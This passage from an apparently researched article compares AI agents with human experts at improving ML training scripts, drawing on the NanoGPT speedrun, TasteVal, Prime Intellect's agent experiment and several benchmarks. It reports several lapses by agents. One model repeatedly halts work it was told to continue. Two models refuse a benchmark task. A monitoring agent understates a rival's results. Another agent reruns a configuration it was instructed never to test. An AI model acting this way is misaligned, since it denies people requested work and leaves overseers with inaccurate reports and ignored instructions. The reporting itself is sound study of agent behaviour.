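That is more than twice the 33-fold speedup that contributors achieved over the speedrun's first 82 records, but the comparison is meaningless because the starting scripts differ. Suppose a well-optimized script for some task takes ten seconds. An agent that reaches that time from a careless 700-second script gets a 70-fold speedup, while one that reaches it from a 12-second script gets only a 1.2-fold speedup.

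The NanoGPT test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra at least has a human reference, the best human solution's 3.6-fold speedup. Comparing an agent with an engineer would require knowing how much the engineer can improve the same script for the same time or money.

### Choosing experiments

Much of the work of improving a training script is deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. A person or a language model, acting as the researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every researcher, so being a better programmer gives no advantage.

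The eight tasks are all new and include choosing training data, training language models and fine-tuning them. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret but published another that they did not use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, to give a small language model the lowest loss on good text in all nine. The training script is fixed except for its hyperparameters.

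Every attempt had 40 hours of compute on one H100 GPU. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. They had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read the relevant research.

The main score is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the language model needed. If the expert's final result took 40 hours and a model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

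| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |

(The Fable 5.1 figure leaves out one task, which both it and Opus 5.5 refused to do. Leaving that task out for everyone gives Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.25.)

Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. If anything, this comparison favors the experts, because it sets the best expert on each task against the model's average over six runs. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost about 32 times as much, at $9,123, mostly in salary.

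The interval is wide because the results differ between tasks, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so recent models reach expert results much sooner. The quality of the final result, regardless of how soon a model reached it, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

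The agents also benefited from clear scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts weren't tested under the same conditions. The tasks are also designed to have little noise, which helps researchers who don't check for it. The strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and ignored gains smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, which would hurt its results more on the speedrun.

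A language model sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined published methods largely unchanged.

Owen tested invention directly with InnovationEval, in which an agent tries to match the gain from a new training method it has never seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. On this task, more money for experiments didn't make up for not having the researchers' idea, but the result doesn't show whether agents or human researchers are cheaper, since the humans' costs are unknown.

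### Agents and people together

In practice, engineers use agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

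This pilot compared two models rather than people with and without AI. It shows that a better model makes an engineer faster. Finding out whether the engineer still adds much to what Fable 5 can do would require a third group in which the agent worked alone.

### Why agents do better on a fresh script

People need time to learn a script before they can improve it. One contributor METR interviewed spent about 70 hours on a first speedrun record, mostly learning the code and the submission process. At $150 an hour, that is $10,500. The same person's latest record took about ten minutes. An eight-hour test therefore tests experts while they are still learning, whereas METR's $2,500 price applies to people who already know the script well. An employer who would have to hire a newcomer might find the agent cheaper even on the speedrun.

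The comparison also depends on how many known techniques are still untried. METR roughly estimates that a 1% improvement to the speedrun takes about two hours of human work with an idea borrowed from elsewhere, and about eight times as long with an original idea. Agents are good at finding and combining published methods, most of which are still unused on a new task. By record 78 of the speedrun, contributors had already tried a large share of them.

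METR explains the pattern with an apple-picking model. An agent that can reach only certain apples picks those quickly and then runs out. Running it again doesn't help because the second run finds the same apples. GPT-5.5's run fits this explanation. It produced about 650 versions of the script, mostly new combinations of how long to train past the schedule, how to average the weights and how often to check the loss.

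Under the model, only earlier work by agents, not by people, should change how the two compare. This seems doubtful for the speedrun. It would hold if people found easy and hard improvements at the same rate, but contributors used the borrowed ideas first, and agents are most likely to find those.

Prime Intellect's longest run shows that whether an agent or an engineer is cheaper depends on how much the script has already been improved. Fable 5 cut the optimizer track's step count by 17% in 8.7 days on eight GPUs, or about 1,670 GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for an H100, that is about $4,200, plus the cost of the language model and the extra cost of the faster H200s. If human progress on that track cost $2,500 per 1%, the same improvement would cost about $43,000 in labor, and the agent would be far cheaper. At the early speedrun's $200 per 1%, the labor would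 cost $3,400, slightly less than the agent. The true labor cost may be closer to the lower figure, because the optimizer track was only a few months old and nearly all the winning ideas came from published work. However, METR's estimates cover only the wall-clock track.

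## Where do agents that modify training scripts fail, cheating aside?

Agents can waste much of a search without cheating. Some failures are obvious, such as running out of GPU memory or writing a script that crashes. Others are harder to spot because the script trains normally but the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the result. The fullest account of these failures comes from an experiment that Prime Intellect ran in May 2026 on the speedrun's optimizer track.

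### Two agents and 10,000 runs

For two weeks, Prime Intellect let two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, compete to lower the number of training steps. Both could read the track's public entries, train on the company's idle machines and keep notes in files.

The agents weren't fully autonomous, because people stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to tell an agent to follow the rules, drop a method it had spent too long on, or start again. In one early message that mattered a lot, they explained that the goal was to keep improving on each new record, not just to beat the 3,500 steps of the standard Muon script. The written instructions had included this from the start, but the agents hadn't acted on it.

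The experiment used about 14,000 H200-hours. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the public archive, contains 10,428 runs from four rounds.

| Round | Starting point | Claude's runs | Codex's runs | Claude's best | Codex's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The public benchmark | 605 | 2,165 | 3,100 | 3,296, then 3,205 after the agents exchanged notes |
| Novelty | Only new ideas allowed | 81 | 254 | No improvement | No improvement |
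| Second | Both agents' earlier work | 459 | 2,729 | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | The second round's results and newer public entries | 1,059 | 3,076 | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Both agents finished ahead of the best public human entry, which needed 3,225 steps when they began and 2,990 by the end. Codex made almost four times as many runs as Claude and, according to Bakouch, used 7.5 times as many tokens, but its final result needed 20 more steps than Claude's.

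Both records relied heavily on other people's methods. The two final recipes include Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon by a contestant called nilin, and the SOAP optimizer. In a thank-you note for the announcement, Claude called nilin's work "literally the backbone" of its third-round recipe. GPT-5.5 did far worse in August without internet access, getting no lower than 3,234 steps. That run also lasted only 1.1 days and had no notes from Claude, so not being able to see the public entries is probably only part of the reason.

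### A new optimizer at the old learning rate

When an agent tried a new optimizer, it sometimes tuned the settings unique to that optimizer without first retuning the learning rate.

This makes the comparison unfair, because the right learning rate depends on how large an optimizer's updates are. In the one-parameter example at the start, where the loss is w², a learning rate of 0.4 brings the loss almost to zero in ten steps. If a new optimizer makes every update three times as large in the same direction, the same learning rate multiplies w by −1.4 on each step, and the loss is over 800 after ten steps. The new optimizer does as well as the old one when its learning rate is lowered to 0.13, but an agent that tests it only at 0.4 will wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

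Prime Intellect thinks this is how the agents came to drop SOAP, and a related optimizer called Shampoo, in the first round. SOAP later became part of both record recipes, so the agents had given up on a useful component. The first test wasn't necessarily wrong, though, because the final recipes apply SOAP to only some of the network's matrices and also use Muon variants.

The remedy is to try a few learning rates before comparing optimizers. Three trials would have taken about four GPU-hours, so compute can't have been the obstacle, and the harness allowed them, so the fault seems to lie mainly with the models. Later models may still have this fault, since Kimi K3 also dropped SOAP in August after repairing its own version.

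### Runs that end too soon

Codex sometimes stopped a run before the learning rate had finished falling. Stopping weak trials early is a reasonable way to save computing time, but it goes wrong when two recipes have different schedules. A high learning rate keeps the loss high, and much of the improvement comes when the rate finally drops. These losses are invented:

| Schedule | Loss after 2,000 steps | Loss at the end |
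|---|---|---|
| Learning rate falls steadily | 3.45 | 3.285 |
| Learning rate stays high, then falls quickly | 3.50 | 3.279 |

An agent that stops both runs at 2,000 steps will keep the worse recipe. Stopping this early consistently puts schedules that hold the learning rate high for longer at a disadvantage, and such schedules were among the winning ideas in the August experiment.

Shortening the whole schedule is a better way to save time than stopping a run early, because the learning rate still falls to its end point. One agent in August screened its ideas this way, in runs of 2,400 steps, with an unchanged recipe as a control. Prime Intellect introduced the eight-run test for its August records partly because agents had cut runs short. The company expected the best models not to need the test but wrote the rules for models that still had the habit. The habit therefore comes from the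 model. The harness can keep it from producing a false record, but can't stop an agent from discarding a good idea during screening.

### Adding parts and rarely removing them

Both agents kept adding components to their recipes and seldom tested whether the old ones still helped. A recipe can therefore contain parts that do nothing or make it worse, and every later experiment then tests the new idea in combination with those parts.

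In the third round, Claude pruned its recipe thoroughly, which saved about 20 steps. Without that pruning, Claude would have finished at about 2,950 steps, level with Codex. Claude's final recipe has Soft-Muon and another Muon variant switched off, while Codex's still includes both. The idea of pruning came partly from people. Prime Intellect thanks Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, for reminding the company early on to do it.

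A keep-or-revert loop makes this worse. If removing a component leaves the loss unchanged, the loop puts the component back because the loss didn't improve. A rule that accepts the simpler script when the losses are equal would fix this, provided the agent repeats the test often enough to know that they are equal.

The strongest models in August pruned their recipes without a reminder, which suggests that the model is the main cause and the acceptance rule contributes.

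### Circling the same settings

Codex could spend hours adjusting one group of hyperparameters. In the second round it made 2,729 runs to Claude's 459, and the two finished three steps apart. Codex also wrote and reread its notes far more than Claude did. This helped it recover after its context filled up, but Prime Intellect suspects the notes also kept it on the same approach, because they were mostly about the recipe it was already tuning.

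The same problem appeared in two other long runs. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image classifier over about ten weeks and 100 experiments. Its first change raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Progress slowed sharply after 13 experiments. Only six of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 points, and none of the last 12 of those 29 did.

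The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code as well as the settings. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59% over the next 25 experiments. Because the agent got the papers and the permission to change code at the same time, it's impossible to tell which one mattered.

Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the workflow for the agent's small, safe changes, which are the sensible choice when a loop keeps only changes that help immediately. They are right about the incentive, but their results suggest that the model contributed too. Late in the project, when the instructions called for bold ideas, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another small variation. After a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes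 until someone prompted it again.

A harness can do some of that prompting. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments on book recommendations by an Amazon team. In one of the team's two systems, a single experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training scripts, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave advice only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. When the window was three experiments, noise triggered the advice, and when it was eight, the advice came too late.

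The most useful advice was that the problem lay in the input data, not in the model. The first agent had been recombining the same compressed features. After the advice, it built new features from the books that customers bought together. Within three experiments, the rate at which six recommended books included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. The team had no control run without the advice, so the first agent might have found this on its own.

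Written notes were less reliable. In Amazon's other system, the instructions stated that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and must not be tested again. The agent still tested it at least six times over several runs, each time reasoning that circumstances had changed. Retesting can help when the rest of the recipe has changed, as it did for Claude Opus 5 in August. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents lost track of instructions when the harness condensed a long history to make room for more. If a configuration must never be run, having a program reject it is safer than relying on the agent's memory.

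### Missing what other people publish

During the two weeks, other contestants steadily lowered the public record, but neither agent checked regularly for new entries. An agent working from an old record may spend days on gains smaller than those others have already published.

Claude found Contra-Muon by accident, when a person restarted it after it had stopped working and the new session began by downloading the latest public entries. Codex took about 74 hours to get from its first test of NorMuon, which rescales Muon's updates after the main calculation, to its first test of MuonEq, which rescales them before it. Claude read more of other people's code than Codex, which mostly read its own results and the benchmark's old records.

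The harness is the more likely cause here, since Claude used new entries well once it had them. Prime Intellect recommends building a regular check into the loop. We can't tell from the August runs whether later models have improved, because those runs had no internet access. In preliminary tests that Bakouch described in July, though, one Claude model found a paper that the other models had missed, and it led to the best result.

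### Stopping to wait for a user

The failure that wasted the most time in the first round was that Claude stopped every nine or ten hours, announced that no further improvement was possible and waited. It had instructions to continue without asking for help and, if it ran out of ideas, to start another agent to look for some. Bakouch estimates that Claude was idle for a third of the time, which came to about 22 hours in the first round alone.

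The log of one such stop covers less than four hours of work. Claude declared the session finished four times, each time resuming with different ideas. The fifth time, it wrote that the search was "exhausted" and did nothing for two and a half hours, until a person told it to keep going.

Claude ran out of promising changes to its recipe and took this as evidence that the recipe couldn't improve. Its best result in that round was 3,100 steps, 170 more than it eventually needed, although much of the later progress came from newly available methods.

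Codex almost never stopped, though it worked from the same kind of instructions, which Claude had largely written. The model, or the coding tool around it, is therefore a more likely cause of the stopping than the instructions. To remedy this, the August harness repeated the goal whenever an agent got stuck.

Other models still stop early without such help. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction and quit after about 65 seconds without running any experiments.

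### Misreporting a rival's results

Claude sometimes made Codex's results look worse than they were. When Prime Intellect asked about the novelty round, Claude answered that Codex had never repeated an experiment with a different seed. Codex had done so, but Claude's search missed the files because Codex had named them differently.

A Claude agent that monitored both searches made a more serious mistake when its table listed Codex's best result as 3,027 steps, although Codex had a valid result at about 2,950. The monitor explained that Codex had not formally saved the better run, but nobody had told it to leave out unsaved runs, and it included some of Claude's unsaved runs. Anyone who relied on the table might have stopped the wrong search or ignored a recipe worth copying.

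Prime Intellect presents these examples as impressions, not measurements. The file names suggest that at least one error was carelessness, and there was no equivalent test of how Codex described Claude, so it is too early to conclude that models favor their own work. Calculating the results table directly from the training logs avoids the problem whatever its cause. The August experiment provides little evidence about whether newer models make the same mistake, because a fixed program validated records and the agents worked separately.

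### New ideas on request

Prime Intellect devoted one round to original ideas. Each proposal had to pass a check that it was neither a known method nor just a change of settings. The agents wrote up many ideas and made 335 runs, but none beat the baseline.

Known methods were off limits, so a preference for safer options can't explain the agents' failure. But the 335 runs are only 3% of the total, and a new optimizer may need many trials to find the right settings. The same agents tended to abandon new optimizers too early, so some of the ideas may have been better than their results suggest. None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new method, so no later model has clearly done better.

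*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' ability to invent methods on 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one component, such as the optimizer or the loss function, and it sees the code of at least three human methods. It can run three tests before submitting. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50.

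The new method also has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. The task score is the geometric mean of the method's scores in those settings, which penalizes methods tuned to a single one. A method that scores 64, 64 and 8 gets 32, whereas an ordinary average would give it 45.

| Area | Best human methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
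| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 27.8 |
| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 | 26.9 | 12.4 |

None of the three models matched the human methods overall, but all three beat them in optimization and theory, the area that includes optimizers and hyperparameter search. Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are far from reliably beating human methods, but their results support this least for the work most like the optimizer track.

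The finding that tuning is easier than invention needs a qualification. Five models also received a second version of the instructions, which asked for engineering improvements instead of a new method. Three scored higher with it, while the two strongest, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about the same with either version. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly combined parts of the human methods in front of them and presented the result as new, so higher scores don't show that the ideas were original.

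More freedom often made the results worse. On five tasks that involved training language models, four of the five models tested as agents did worse when they could divide a fixed amount of computing among up to 20 smaller tests instead of a few full-sized ones. These models lacked the separate skill of choosing small experiments that predict the result of a large one. In another test, an evolutionary search received feedback from only two of the three settings. Its scores on those two held steady or rose, while its score on the hidden one fell. That failure has more to do with the feedback than with the model, since results from only a few settings can't distinguish a general improvement from a narrow one.

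### Worse than leaving the code alone

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten research repositories, each with a working training method to improve. The agent had four hours on one GPU and a quick test to guide it. Its code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden test scored the resulting model. The original method scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.

Six systems made 290 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort and averaged a score of 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores look worse than they are because a perfect score is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty.

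In 124 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1 and would have done better to submit the original code. About 80 of these scored between 0.09 and 0.1, and some of those shortfalls may be noise. Another 19 produced no usable model, either because the agent left no working code or because the long run didn't save a model that the test could load.

Chi and colleagues also had a language model sort the changes. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only run settings, such as training length, learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example with a new loss function. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the submissions that changed only settings. Stronger models changed the learning method more often, so the gap doesn't show that doing so would help a weaker model.

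The largest gains came from familiar methods. In one task, a model learns to solve Sokoban puzzles by trial and error, and with the original method it solved 17% of them. Several agents switched to imitation learning, which took good judgment about the problem but is an old technique. They generated puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy those moves. The model then solved every test puzzle.

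Agents often don't go beyond tuning partly because of a harness setting, the level of reasoning effort. The share of submissions that changed how the model learned was 8% at the lowest level and 64% at the highest, with average scores of 0.094 and 0.196. Of the 19 attempts that produced no model, 12 were at the two lowest levels.
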